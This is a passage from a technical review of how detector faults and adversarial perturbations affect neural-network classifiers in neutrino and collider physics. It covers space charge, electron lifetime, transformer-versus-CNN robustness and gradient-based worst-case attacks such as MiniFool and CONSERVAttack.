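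A map also becomes less accurate as the displacements change over time. Between February 2016 and September 2018, the displacements at four places in MicroBooNE varied by up to 4%, or 6 mm for a 15 cm displacement. Seasonal changes in the number of muons can explain at most one percentage point of this variation. The team suspects convection, since liquid argon circulates at several millimetres per second, about as fast as the ions drift.

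### What space charge does to a classifier

The correction map applies to points already reconstructed in three dimensions. A pixel map comes from an earlier stage, so a network that takes it as input receives the full distortion rather than the 4 mm residual. This need not matter if the simulated training events contain the same distortion, but a difference between the simulated and real distortions could matter. MicroBooNE's simulation assumed that the ion density did not vary with height or along the beam, and it left out the flow of argon. The simulated displacements resembled the real ones but differed in detail.

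None of the studies described here varies space charge alone and measures how a classifier responds. MicroBooNE's physics analyses vary the drift field, but that tests the whole selection, not the classifier by itself. The effect on classifiers is therefore mostly inferred from the effect on tracks.

A convolutional network would probably tolerate the bending itself, because the track curves so little over short distances. If a 2.5 m track bows by 5 cm, any 10 cm stretch of it departs from a straight line by less than 0.1 mm, far less than one pixel. Small filters could hardly detect such a curve, although deeper layers, which combine information from larger areas, might. Errors seem more likely where a classifier relies on absolute position, for example to reject cosmic rays near the walls, or on energy loss per centimetre.

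A fairly easy direct test would be to simulate the same events with no displacement, with the simulated displacement map and with the map measured from data, and then compare the classifier's scores event by event. The difference in scores between the last two samples is the realistic error. The sample without displacement gives an upper reference for that error, because it corresponds to leaving space charge out of the training simulation altogether.

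### Surface detectors and underground detectors

Rock shields an underground detector from nearly all cosmic-ray muons, so very few ions accumulate. For this reason, Abratenko and colleagues expected negligible space charge in DUNE's single-phase far detector. DUNE's near detector is less well shielded, but its drift distance is only 0.5 m. By the $L^2$ rule, its distortion would be about 26 times smaller than MicroBooNE's at the same field and muon rate. Decays of argon-39, a radioactive isotope in natural argon, might still have caused a noticeable space-charge effect in an alternative far-detector design with a 12 m drift.

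ProtoDUNE-SP had no such shielding. It drifted electrons over 3.6 m at 500 volts per centimetre. For those values the simplified formula predicts a distortion of about 13% at the cathode, but the distortion reportedly reached 25% in parts of the detector. The formula gave twice the measured value for MicroBooNE and perhaps half of it for ProtoDUNE-SP, so it cannot replace a map made from data. Space charge is a low priority when testing a classifier for DUNE's far detector, but tests for SBND and ICARUS, which are near the surface, should include it.

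### Charge lost to impurities

Oxygen, water and other impurities in the argon capture drifting electrons. If $Q_0$ is the charge at the start of the drift and $\tau$ the electron lifetime, the charge left after a time $t$ is

$$Q = Q_0\, e^{-t/\tau}$$

After a drift of 3 milliseconds, 74% of the charge survives if the lifetime is 10 milliseconds, but only 37% if it is 3 milliseconds. (Silicon sensors also lose charge, to defects caused by radiation.)

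Charge loss makes brightness depend on distance from the wires, which can hide the doubled charge that marks the start of a photon's shower. With a lifetime of 3 milliseconds, an electron-positron pair whose charge takes 3 milliseconds to drift to the wires would deliver only 74% of the charge of a single electron beside them. A classifier that used only brightness would misclassify the photon as an electron.

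Over short distances, however, the loss is nearly uniform. Charge takes about 91 microseconds to drift ten centimetres, and with a lifetime of 3 milliseconds, only 3% of it disappears in that time. Small features in an image, such as the brightening of a track towards its end, therefore keep almost the same shape.

Experiments correct for the loss by multiplying each signal by $e^{t/\tau}$. This restores the average brightness but multiplies the noise by the same factor, 2.7 in the worst case above, and it cannot recover pulses too weak for the software to find. The correction also depends on measuring the lifetime accurately. If the true lifetime is 3 milliseconds and the analyst uses a value 10% too high, the corrected charge from a 3-millisecond drift is 9% too low. If the true lifetime is 10 milliseconds, the same 10% error makes the corrected charge less than 3% too low.

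### Gain errors and wires that catch electrons

A gain error, unlike charge loss, has the same effect at every drift distance. If it affects a whole plane, that view becomes brighter or dimmer than the other two. An error in the amplifiers' shaping time changes the width of the pulses, so tracks look thicker or thinner along the time axis.

MicroBooNE physicists tested a uniform change of scale in an early study, *A Deep Neural Network for Pixel-Level Electromagnetic Particle Identification* (Adams, Alrashed and colleagues, 2018). Their network labels each pixel as background, track or shower. They needed the test because the images had not yet been calibrated, and typical pulse heights in data and simulation differed by 20–30%.

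Physicists labelled the pixels by hand in 100 real events in which a muon stopped and decayed into an electron. The network disagreed with their labels on 1.8% of the pixels on average. When the team multiplied all the pixel values by a constant, a 25% change raised the disagreement by less than one percentage point. The network was therefore fairly insensitive to scale, although an increase of nearly one point would raise the disagreement by about half.

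A second study in the same paper may explain why the network tolerated rescaling. Adams and colleagues hid most of an event and ran the network on the rest. With only five pixels from the middle of a muon track, the network barely distinguished a track from a shower, but its confidence rose as they revealed more of the straight line. Near the muon's stopping point, where the energy loss rises steeply, a few pixels were enough. Rescaling an image preserves both the straightness of the track and the rise in brightness towards its end. But only one event illustrates this, and the very high energy loss near the stopping point, not just its rise, may also have helped the network.

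The pixel-scaling test was also gentler than a real loss of gain in one respect. Image preparation set every pixel below 10 to zero. If the team rescaled the images after this step, as seems likely, lowering the scale could not cause any more weak pixels to be set to zero. The older MicroBooNE test on whole events was less reassuring, since shifts of around 30% noticeably lowered the network's neutrino scores.

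Incomplete wire transparency causes a different response error. Electrons should pass the first two wire planes, but in ICARUS the middle plane catches some of them, so less charge reaches the third. The amount caught varies across the plane. The caught charge adds a single-signed pulse to the normal two-sided one, which enlarges the positive peak and partly cancels the negative one. Deconvolution assumes a standard pulse shape, so it reconstructs the wrong amount of charge wherever the real shape differs.

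### ICARUS under poor conditions

In October 2025, Bhat and colleagues published ICARUS tests covering three of these problems: high noise, low electron lifetime and wires that catch electrons. They tested the signal-finding networks, not event classifiers. Abratenko and colleagues gave a fuller account in their 2026 paper on ICARUS and SBND.

The team trained one version of the network on a nominal sample with fixed detector settings. For a second version, they drew new random values of ten settings after every ten events. These settings included noise, lifetime, gain, shaping time and the pulse shape on the middle plane, but not space charge. The team compared both versions with the conventional threshold method on simulated neutrino events with cosmic rays.

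The score is again efficiency multiplied by purity for signal regions. The exact formula for the efficiency is

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{true}}} \sum_{r} \min\left(1, \sum_{i \in r} p_i\right)$$

where $N_{\text{true}}$ is the number of true signal regions and $p_i$ is the network's output for pixel $i$ in region $r$. Purity has the same form, with the sum running over the regions that the network claims and the true labels in place of $p_i$. In effect, one correctly labelled pixel is enough for a whole region to count as found.

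On the first plane, none of the conditions had much effect on any method. The middle plane is harder because the two halves of its pulses are closer to equal, so they tend to cancel when a signal is long. The table gives the results for the middle plane.

| Simulated condition | How unusual it is | Conventional method | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more noise | Four standard deviations above the average in the varied sample | Score 7.5% lower than normal | No clear change |
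| Electron lifetime of 2.5 ms | Lower than in any ICARUS physics data | Smaller drop | No clear change |
| Wires catching the most electrons | Worst case observed in ICARUS | Smaller drop | No clear change |

The 2026 paper gives the first drop as 7%. Both papers show the absolute scores of the three methods only in plots. Bhat and colleagues used 10,000 test samples to compare performance at different track angles. They did not give a sample size for the table's three conditions. They describe the networks as stable "up to statistical noise", but without the sample size a reader cannot tell how small a drop the test could have detected.

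Bhat and colleagues call the variations extreme for ICARUS and place them at the edge of the detector's possible performance. The settings are extreme, but they sometimes change the image only modestly. A lifetime of 2.5 milliseconds removes up to 33% of the charge, which corresponds to a drift of about one millisecond. The nominal lifetime of 5 milliseconds already removes 18% over the same drift. Signals with the longest drift were therefore only about 18% fainter in the test than in the nominal training sample. Over MicroBooNE's drift of 2.3 milliseconds, a lifetime of 2.5 milliseconds would remove 60% of the charge.

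The low lifetime also lies within the range of 2 to 10 milliseconds used to train the second network. The high noise is a harder test, because both networks were trained on little or no data like it. Combining 20% more noise with a lifetime of 2.5 milliseconds would be harder still, since it would cut the signal-to-noise ratio at the far side of the detector by nearly a third. The varied sample combines many changes, but they are rarely this large.

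Bhat and colleagues suggest that the coincidence images helped the networks withstand the extreme conditions. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it under those conditions, because the ablation study used SBND events. Running ICARUS networks without the coincidence images on the noisy sample would test the explanation. They also warn that the network may behave unpredictably in a substantially different detector configuration, and dead wires already produced false regions when the training sample contained no dead wires.

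Because one pixel can be enough for full credit on a region, the score may stay the same while the regions shrink. A region's length affects the measured charge because, after the network marks the region, the software draws a straight baseline between its ends and subtracts it from the signal. If the region is too short, this step cuts off part of the pulse, and if it is too long, slow fluctuations in the baseline add to the error. The 2026 paper measures how much of a shower's charge the regions contain, but does not report this for the three extreme samples.

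Charge loss could still affect an event classifier even if signal finding selected the regions perfectly, because their brightness depends on how many electrons reached the wires. To measure how a lower electron lifetime affects the final class, a physicist would have to run the same ICARUS events through signal finding, any lifetime correction and the event classifier, once with a lifetime of 5 milliseconds and once with 2.5.

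## Whether transformers withstand degraded detector images better than convolutional networks

Most of the image classifiers described so far are convolutional networks. Physicists are now also trying transformers, which can combine information from the whole image in every layer. In their 2026 study, Sagar and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, concluded that transformers are more robust, based on a single test in which they halved the resolution of the images. The difference was very large, but it may be due more to how the smaller images were fed into the networks than to the architectures.

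### How each model processes a pixel map

A convolutional network's filters are small, so its early layers process a track with a ten-pixel gap as two separate pieces, and only deeper layers can connect them.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, or vector, that also encodes its position. In ViT-H/14, the version used at Irvine, a patch is 14 pixels wide. Each layer then updates every patch using attention, a weighted average over all the patches. In simplified form, the new vector for patch $i$ is

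$$z_i' = \sum_j a_{ij} V z_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $V$ is a matrix learned in training, and $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the network calculates from $z_i$ and $z_j$. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when $q_i$ and $k_j$ point in similar directions. Two patches on either side of a gap can therefore exchange information in the very first layer, however wide the gap is.

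Attention can also spread a fault. A hot pixel changes the vector of its whole patch, and if that patch gets a large weight, it affects every other patch within a single layer. In a convolutional network without pooling, the pixel's effect would still be confined to a small area after several layers. The two designs therefore give no clear reason to expect either network to be more robust in general.

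A vision-language model adds a text generator to a vision transformer. In LLaMA 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta, a ViT-H/14 encoder converts the image into vectors, which the text generator uses to produce its answer.

### The UC Irvine experiment

Sagar and colleagues simulated electron and muon neutrinos with energies up to 10 GeV in a modular LArTPC measuring 2 by 2 by 7 m. They trained the models on 190,000 events and tested them on another 10,000. The models classified each event as muon-neutrino charged-current, electron-neutrino charged-current or neutral-current. About 74% of the events were charged-current interactions.

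The simulated detector was close to perfect. Electrons drifted at most 30 cm, and the team blurred the charge by about 1 mm per metre of drift, a negligible amount compared with a 5 mm pixel. They describe no electronic noise, dead channels or gaps between modules. They cropped both views of each event to 512 by 512 pixels centred on the interaction, so each image is 2.56 m wide.

The team trained all the weights of the convolutional network and the vision transformer. For the vision-language model, they froze the original weights and trained small corrections to them, a method called low-rank adaptation. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

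$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 65,536. One pass through the training events took about a week on four graphics processors.

This training was essential. When Sagar, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead put a few labelled examples in the prompt, the model assigned every event to the electron-neutrino class and was right 36.8% of the time, according to *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Neutrino Interactions in High-Energy Physics*, the slides for a June talk.

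A language model produces words, so the team had to derive scores from its word probabilities. They forced each answer to begin with the same phrase and recorded the probability of the first piece of each class name. They then raised the three probabilities to the fifth power and rescaled them to add up to 1, which turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, into 0.97, 0.03 and almost 0. The most likely class stays the same, but its new score greatly overstates the model's original confidence.

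| | Vision-language model | Vision transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 29.5 million | 632 million | 21.7 million |
| Passes through the training events | 1 | 10 | 300 |
| Accuracy, full resolution | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUC, full resolution | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy, half resolution | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| AUC, half resolution | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
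| Time per event | 3.4 s | 0.30 s | 0.024 s |

At full resolution, the two transformer models were about equally accurate. With 10,000 test events, the statistical error on each accuracy is about 0.3 points, so a one-point difference is weak evidence that one model is better, especially because the team trained each model only once.

The vision-language model can also explain its answers, for example by pointing to a long, narrow track. Sagar and colleagues warn that it writes these explanations after the fact and that no experts have checked them. When the team removed the descriptions of the three classes from the prompt, accuracy fell only to 0.86 and the explanations remained similar. It is unknown whether an explanation would mention a dead region that had cut a track in two.

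### The results at half resolution

To test robustness, Sagar and colleagues reduced the images to 256 by 256 pixels and ran the models on them without retraining. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 0.43, barely better than assigning every event to the electron-neutrino class.

| Class | Vision-language model, full → half | Vision transformer, full → half | Convolutional network, full → half |
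|---|---|---|---|
| Muon neutrino | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.53 |
| Electron neutrino | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.81 |
| Neutral current | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.91 → 0.76 |

The convolutional network lost nearly all its ability to recognise muon neutrinos. This is surprising because a long muon track is still easy to see in a coarser image.

An earlier version of the preprint gave the convolutional network an accuracy of 0.49 and an AUC of 0.72 at half resolution, and the text of the May 2026 version still contains these numbers. They appear to belong to a smaller network that the team later replaced. The newer accuracy of 0.43 and AUC of 0.70 are more likely to be right for the current network, since 0.70 is the average of its three AUCs in the table above.

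*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Neutrino Event Analysis in High-Energy Physics Experiments* (Sagar, Yankelevich and colleagues, 2025) describes the smaller network, which has 3.4 million parameters. At full resolution, it reports an accuracy of 0.68, a recall (also called efficiency) of 0.78 and an AUC of 0.93 for this network. If the recall is a plain average over the three classes, the accuracy should be at least 0.75 with this mix of events, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong. The larger network may therefore have improved on the smaller one by much less than the difference in their reported accuracies.

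In the abstract of the June talk, Sagar and colleagues describe the vision-language model as more accurate and robust than the other two models. The half-resolution results do not support that claim over the vision transformer, which had the same accuracy and a slightly higher AUC. The preprint's conclusion is more cautious and describes these two models as comparable.

UC Irvine's *AI takes on one of physics’ biggest mysteries* reports that the work has since appeared in *Communications Physics*. The June slides, which cite the journal article throughout, describe the same resolution test but no tests with dead channels, hot pixels, cracks or space charge.

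### How large an image did each network receive?

Sagar and colleagues do not state how they fed the 256-by-256 images into the networks. There are several ways to do this, and the choice could explain much of the result.

Standard versions of ViT-H/14 accept images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the software shrinks larger images to fit. If the team used this size, each pixel that reached the vision transformer covered 11.4 mm, even in the full-resolution test. The half-resolution images have finer pixels than this, at 10 mm. Halving the resolution would then have removed almost no detail that the network received in the full-resolution test, so its three AUCs would stay the same.

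The encoder in the vision-language model takes larger images. According to the slides, it divides an image into about 1,600 patches, which corresponds to a 40-by-40 grid, or 560 by 560 pixels. If the software enlarged both the full-resolution and half-resolution images to fill this grid, the half-resolution events were blurrier but appeared at their normal size. The small loss of accuracy, from 0.87 to 0.85, fits this explanation.

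The convolutional network may instead have received the smaller images directly, in which case every track was half as many pixels long as in training. This would be possible if, like the smaller network of 2025, it uses global average pooling, which averages the final maps over the whole image and so lets a network process images of any size.

This would also change the balance between tracks and showers. A straight track from the centre to the edge covers 256 of 262,144 pixels (about 0.1%) at full resolution and 128 of 65,536 (about 0.2%) at half resolution. A shower that fills a solid patch covers the same share of the image at both resolutions. Global average pooling would therefore roughly double the response to the track and leave the response to the shower unchanged, a combination the network was not trained on.

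If the team instead placed the small image in the middle of a blank 512-by-512 one, muons would have been even harder to identify. A muon loses about 2 MeV per centimetre in argon, so most forward-going muons above 0.3 GeV travel more than 1.28 m and leave the original image. In the padded image, their tracks would stop halfway to the edge, like pion tracks. An AUC of 0.53 for muon neutrinos would then be unsurprising.

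The brightness of tracks may also have changed. A track one pixel wide usually fills two pixels of each two-by-two block it crosses. Averaging the block halves the track's brightness, while summing doubles it. Either change is much larger than the shifts of around 30% that noticeably lowered the scores of MicroBooNE's early event classifier.

The transformers' accuracy of 0.85 shows that the coarser images still contain most of the necessary information. Two quick checks could help explain why the convolutional network failed to use it. The first is to copy each pixel of the small image into a two-by-two block, which restores the original track lengths, and run the same network again. If its accuracy recovers, the change of scale was the problem. The second is to train the same architecture on half-resolution images, which would measure how much accuracy it loses when it has been trained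 at that scale.

### Pretraining, size and tuning

Even if all three models received the images at the same scale, they differed in much more than architecture. The vision transformer has 29 times as many parameters as the convolutional network. According to the slides, the vision-language model's encoder had already been trained on six billion image-text pairs. Such a collection contains sharp and blurred pictures of many sizes, which could make a network less sensitive to changes in resolution. The vision transformer was probably pretrained too, since ten passes through 190,000 events would be very little training for a network of its size.

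In *Towards foundation-style models for energy-frontier heterogeneous neutrino detectors via self-supervised pre-training*, Alonso-Monsalve, Cufino and colleagues (2026) measured how much pretraining matters by training the same transformer from random weights and from pretrained ones. They used simulated events from FASERCal, a proposed neutrino detector at CERN. In the main pretraining task, they hid 75% of the occupied patches in each event and had the network reconstruct them.

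Pretraining raised the AUC for neutral-current events from 0.885 to 0.943. This gain of 0.058 is larger than the difference of 0.04 at full resolution between the transformers and the convolutional network at Irvine. A pretrained network given 1,000 labelled events reached an average AUC of 0.818 for identifying the neutrino type, slightly better than the 0.807 reached by a network without pretraining given 10,000 events. The two studies used different detectors and kinds of pretraining, but researchers who compare architectures without accounting for pretraining could easily attribute its benefits to the architecture.

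Pretraining did not make every change in the data less harmful, however. Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues also tested their networks on events from a different neutrino-interaction simulator. The average AUC for recognising charm quarks fell by 0.143 both for the network trained from random weights (from 0.790 to 0.647) and for the best pretrained one (from 0.864 to 0.721). The pretrained network still scored higher on both sets of events.

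Network size alone is a less likely explanation for the collapse at Irvine, because the current convolutional network is about six times as large as the old one, yet its AUC at half resolution is no better. The team may have fed the smaller images to both networks in the same way, so this is only weak evidence about the architecture.

Tuning may also have affected the comparison. In the 2025 paper, the team trained the convolutional network with a learning rate of one millionth, 200 times lower than for the vision-language model. The learning rate sets the size of each correction to the weights. Such a low value is unusual for a network trained from scratch, and the network may not have reached its best performance. To rule this out for the current network, the team would need to try a range of learning rates and choose the one that performs best on separate validation events.

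### A transformer with a detector error

Halving the resolution is a poor way to simulate a detector fault. It affects the whole image evenly and can preserve all the charge, unlike dead channels and hot pixels. An experiment that chose to use coarser images could also retrain its classifier on them.

Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues came closer to testing a detector fault. They changed the energy scale of all the FASERCal calorimeters together by up to 10% in either direction and ran the trained transformer on the same 3,200 events each time. The average AUC for the neutrino type stayed between 0.9326 and 0.9331, and the average error in the position of the interaction point changed by about 0.13 mm.

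This result is reassuring about a shared gain error, but it does not show that transformers tolerate such an error better than convolutional networks, because the study did not test a convolutional network. Rescaling also had little effect on MicroBooNE's convolutional network for labelling pixels, so both architectures may tolerate a uniform change well.

The team also removed the signals of entire subdetectors from the trained network's input. Without the muon spectrometer, the AUC for muon neutrinos fell from 0.949 to 0.916. Without the main calorimeter, where the interactions take place, the average AUC for the neutrino type fell from 0.928 to 0.806, and the mean error in locating the interaction point grew from 21 mm to 966 mm. Attention cannot replace information that no other part of the detector recorded. Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues caution that removing a whole subdetector differs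 from making it biased or inefficient, and they say the method still needs to be tested with dead or inefficient channels, among other tests, before it is used in an experiment.

Pretraining gives a reason to expect some tolerance of dead regions, because the network learned to reconstruct hidden patches. But the final classifier was trained on complete events, so a test with dead channels is needed to establish whether it retains this ability.

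### Designing a fair comparison

A useful measure for comparing a convolutional network $C$ with a transformer $T$ is the difference between their losses of accuracy:

$$D = (A_C^{\text{clean}} - A_C^{\text{fault}}) - (A_T^{\text{clean}} - A_T^{\text{fault}})$$

A positive $D$ means the convolutional network lost more. For the Irvine resolution test with the vision transformer, $D$ is $(0.80 - 0.43) - (0.86 - 0.85) = 0.36$. A physicist could attribute such a difference to the architecture only if the rest of the comparison were as equal as possible.

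Pretraining is the hardest factor to equalise. The physicist could train both architectures from random weights, then repeat the experiment with both pretrained on the same images. If $D$ is large only when the transformer alone has been pretrained, the architecture is not the cause. Both networks should also be similar in size and get the same number of tuning attempts, and each pixel in their input images should cover the same distance in the detector.

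Each architecture also needs to be trained with several seeds. If the loss of accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, five seeds per architecture give a standard error on $D$ of $\sqrt{1/5 + 1/5} = 0.63$ points from this source alone. A difference of 36 points would far exceed that error, but a difference of 1 point could be due to the choice of seeds.

Both networks should then classify the same events with the same randomly drawn faults, so that neither gets easier dead channels by chance. The faults should include gaps narrower and wider than a transformer's patch, at different positions relative to the patch boundaries, because a ten-pixel gap may have a different effect when it falls inside one 14-pixel patch than when it damages two neighbouring ones.

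Running time limits how many faults a physicist can test. At the speeds reported for Irvine, 100 runs over 10,000 events would take about seven hours with the convolutional network, three and a half days with the vision transformer and 39 days with the vision-language model. Since the two transformer models performed similarly, it would make sense to compare the vision transformer with the convolutional network first, and then run the vision-language model only on the faults where those two perform differently.

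## Searching for the worst perturbation within measurement uncertainties

A search for a worst-case perturbation starts from a limit on how far the inputs may move, rather than from a fault that a physicist has chosen, as in the tests described so far.

### Why random tests can miss a weakness

Take the simplest classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its $D$ inputs, $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose every weight has the same size $|w|$, though some are positive and others negative, and a perturbation moves each input up or down by $e$. If the directions are random, most of the moves cancel, and the score typically shifts by

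$$\Delta_{\text{random}} \approx e\,|w|\,\sqrt{D}$$

If instead every input with a positive weight moves down and every input with a negative weight moves up, each move lowers the score and the effects add:

$$\Delta_{\text{aligned}} = e\,|w|\,D$$

The aligned shift is $\sqrt{D}$ times larger. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100.

Repeating the random test hardly helps. If the weights have size 1 and $e$ is 0.01, random moves in 10,000 inputs typically shift the score by 1, while aligned moves shift it by 100. An event whose score is 10 above the threshold changes class if every input moves by just over 0.001 in the worst direction. Random moves of 0.01 have less than a one in $10^{21}$ chance of changing its class.

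In general the ratio is $\sum|w_i| / \sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. It is largest when the weights are equal, and then it is the square root of the number of inputs that can change. If one input dominates, the ratio is close to 1, and a random test finds a shift nearly as large as the worst one. DUNE's three pixel maps contain 750,000 pixels, so the ratio can reach 866, but if only 1,800 lit pixels may change, it is at most 42. For a classifier with 12 inputs, it is at most 3.5.

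Experiments on photographs show a similar gap for real networks, which are not linear. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart in a standard set of small images with 3,072 inputs each. A gradient-based search could change the predicted class of about 90% of the test images. The team then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. Perturbations up to twice as large as the one the search had found changed the class of only 0.17% of the images. The share rose to 2.6% for perturbations up to five times as large, and to 41% for those up to ten times as large.

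The last figure is far higher than the linear calculation predicts. If the boundary between the classes were flat, perturbations ten times as large would succeed on only about 0.003% of the images. Either the real boundary curves towards many images, or the search did not find the smallest harmful change. Random tests are weak in high dimensions, but not quite as weak as the formula implies.

### Using the gradient to attack a jet classifier

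In a neural network, the gradient plays the part of the weights. It gives the rate at which the output changes with each input, and training software already calculates it. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$, the measure of error that training reduces:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This takes one gradient calculation per event, whereas the one-pixel searches on images could need thousands of trials.

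In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) used the method on classifiers that separate the jets of fast-moving Z bosons from ordinary jets. They trained two networks on the same simulated jets. The low-level network received the momentum and two angular coordinates of up to 64 pieces of each jet, or 192 numbers. The high-level network first reduced these numbers to four properties of the whole jet, including its mass. The AUC was 0.88 for the low-level network and 0.79 for the high-level network.

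Nachman and Shimmin measured the damage with the relative discovery significance, $\epsilon_S/\sqrt{\epsilon_B}$, where $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_B$ are the shares of signal and background that pass the threshold. This is the factor by which a classifier improves a search for a rare signal, so a value below 1 means the search would do better without the classifier. For example, a classifier that keeps 50% of the signal and 4% of the background has a value of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The low-level network's best value was about 2.5, and the high-level network reached 1.5.

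The first attack changed each signal jet in ten gradient steps, shifting the momenta by at most about 1% and the angular coordinates by at most 0.01. Both networks lost about 30% of their significance, and an experiment would need twice as much data to recover it. For the high-level network, the threshold that was best on clean jets now gave a value below 1.

The first attack altered only signal jets and did nothing to discourage changes that an analyst would notice. For the second, Nachman and Shimmin trained another network to alter jets and applied it to both signal and background. Training rewarded the network for making signal look like background and penalized it for changing a background jet's mass, momentum or classifier score. At the threshold chosen on clean simulation, the low-level classifier's significance fell by about 25% and the high-level classifier's by about 15%.

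The usual checks did not reveal the second attack. Physicists compare real and simulated data in a control region, where there is little signal. Nachman and Shimmin used altered background jets in place of real data and compared them with clean simulation in this region. The chi-squared for jet mass was 37.8 for 40 degrees of freedom, which is excellent agreement, and the jet momentum and the classifier's score also agreed well.

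The high-level network's smaller loss was partly due to the test's design, because that network depends heavily on the jet's mass, which the attack had to preserve. But when the team stopped training the low-level network early, at the point where it only matched the high-level one, the attack hardly affected it. They suspect that the subtle information that makes a low-level network better is also the easiest to disturb, although some networks with different random starting weights did not follow this trend.

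### Weighing each change against its measurement error

A limit of 1% on every input ignores the fact that a detector measures some quantities better than others. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, built the measurement errors into the search. For each event, their program looks for the altered input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i - x'_i}{s\,\sigma_i}\right)^2 + \beta\,\big(f(x') - g\big)^2$$

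The first term resembles a chi-squared and measures how far the $N$ inputs have moved, in units of their errors $\sigma_i$. In the second term, $f$ is the score of the class the network originally chose, and $g$ is the score the attacker wants it to have, usually 0. The attack parameter $s$ scales all the errors together, and $s = 1$ gives their nominal values. If changing the class would make the first term too large, the program leaves the class unchanged.

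The first term restricts the size of the changes but not their pattern. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, moving every input by one standard deviation adds a penalty of 1, which exactly offsets the gain from lowering the score from 1 to 0. The search aligns its changes with the gradient, which ordinary measurement errors of the same average size almost never do.

Flek and colleagues developed the method for IceCube, which reported seven astrophysical tau-neutrino candidates in 2024, with an expected background of 0.5 events. One of the networks in that analysis separates tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos, the main background, using three images per event, each showing the signals of 60 sensors in 500 time bins. Flek's team perturbed only pixels that had recorded light, and assumed an error of 10% on each.

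At $s = 1$, one of the seven candidates changed class. The other six changed only at $s \approx 10$, which corresponds to experimentally excluded errors of 100%. In simulation, electron neutrinos that the network had misclassified as tau neutrinos typically changed class at $s$ of about 1 or less, while genuine tau neutrinos needed much larger values. The candidate that changed at $s = 1$ may therefore be background. With 0.5 background events expected, the chance of at least one is 39%, so a background event among the seven would not be surprising, but a single event cannot confirm the method.

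Unlike a fault test, this scan works on unlabeled real events, because it measures how easily each decision changes rather than whether it is right. Wrong decisions were also easier to change than correct ones in the team's other two applications, handwritten digits and jets. The attack moved about 80% of the misclassified digits to the correct class.

The jets came from simulated CMS events, and the classifier was DeepJet, a tagger with more than 600 inputs. The team could not easily establish a measurement error for each input, so they gave all the scaled inputs the same error. The AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.887 at $s = 0.0003$ and levelled off at 0.752 at $s = 1$. Flek and colleagues conclude that the tagger is robust to changes below 0.02% of the scaled inputs. This offers little reassurance, because detectors measure few quantities that precisely. Individual inputs may also have moved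 by much more than 0.02%, because $s$ sets the penalty for a change but does not limit its size.

### Preserving distributions and correlations

MiniFool perturbs each event separately, so it can shift a whole sample in the same direction. Analysts would notice such a shift, because they routinely compare the distribution of each input in data and simulation. An earlier attack by the same group avoided this shift by redrawing inputs at random from their own distributions until the predicted class changed. Saala points out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics* that redrawing all the inputs destroys the correlations between them. The laws of physics relate many of these quantities in real events, and the correlations are easy to check.

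Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, designed CONSERVAttack to keep both. For each input of each event, the program uses the sign of the gradient to decide whether the value should go up or down. It tries a series of new values in that direction and keeps the one with the smallest

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,D_{\text{JS}} + \beta\,\Delta_F$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance $D_{\text{JS}}$ measures how much the input's histogram has changed over the whole sample. The second term is the relative change in the table of correlations between inputs. If every candidate disturbs the sample too much, the program can leave the value unchanged.

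These limits apply to the sample as a whole, so a single event may move much further than its measurement error, provided that other events move to fill the gap it leaves. This helps explain the very high fooling ratios. On simulated Higgs-boson events with 30 inputs, the attack changed the predicted class of 89% of events, averaged over ten trained networks. On a second task with 87 inputs, separating jets in top-quark events from jets in W-pair events, it changed 67.5%.

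It is less clear how well the changes would escape notice. For the second task, the correlation table changed by 18% on average, which means a typical correlation coefficient moved by at least 0.02. With 10,000 real events, an analyst could measure each coefficient to about 0.01, and there are 3,741 coefficients, so a change of this size ought to be visible. The average Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.045, about the value for a bell curve shifted by a tenth of its width. Bechtle and colleagues judged the agreement by eye because they had no threshold for a significant difference. Analysts who already allow for differences of 10% between data and simulation might accept these changes, but a purely statistical test would probably reject them.

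The team also tried a version in which the analyst checks only the control region. The program preserved distributions and correlations there but could change the remaining events freely. Nearly all the unconstrained events changed class, as expected, and the overall fooling ratio was close to 80%.

Another version of the attack preserved non-linear relations between inputs as well as ordinary correlations. It fooled the network clearly less often than the standard attack did on equally small samples. Calculating these relations was so slow that the team made only 1,000 perturbed test events. Small samples restrict the attack even without this constraint, because each altered event has a larger effect on the histograms.

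### Small changes with no preferred direction

*Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* limits how far each event can change and also checks the whole sample. It assigns input $i$ an error $\sigma_i = f_i|x_i|$, where $f_i$ is a fixed fraction, and lets the input change by at most $N_\sigma\sigma_i$. The first two tasks used $N_\sigma = 3$, so a lepton transverse momentum of 50 GeV with a 2% error, for example, can vary between 47 and 53 GeV.

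Within these limits, the search maximises

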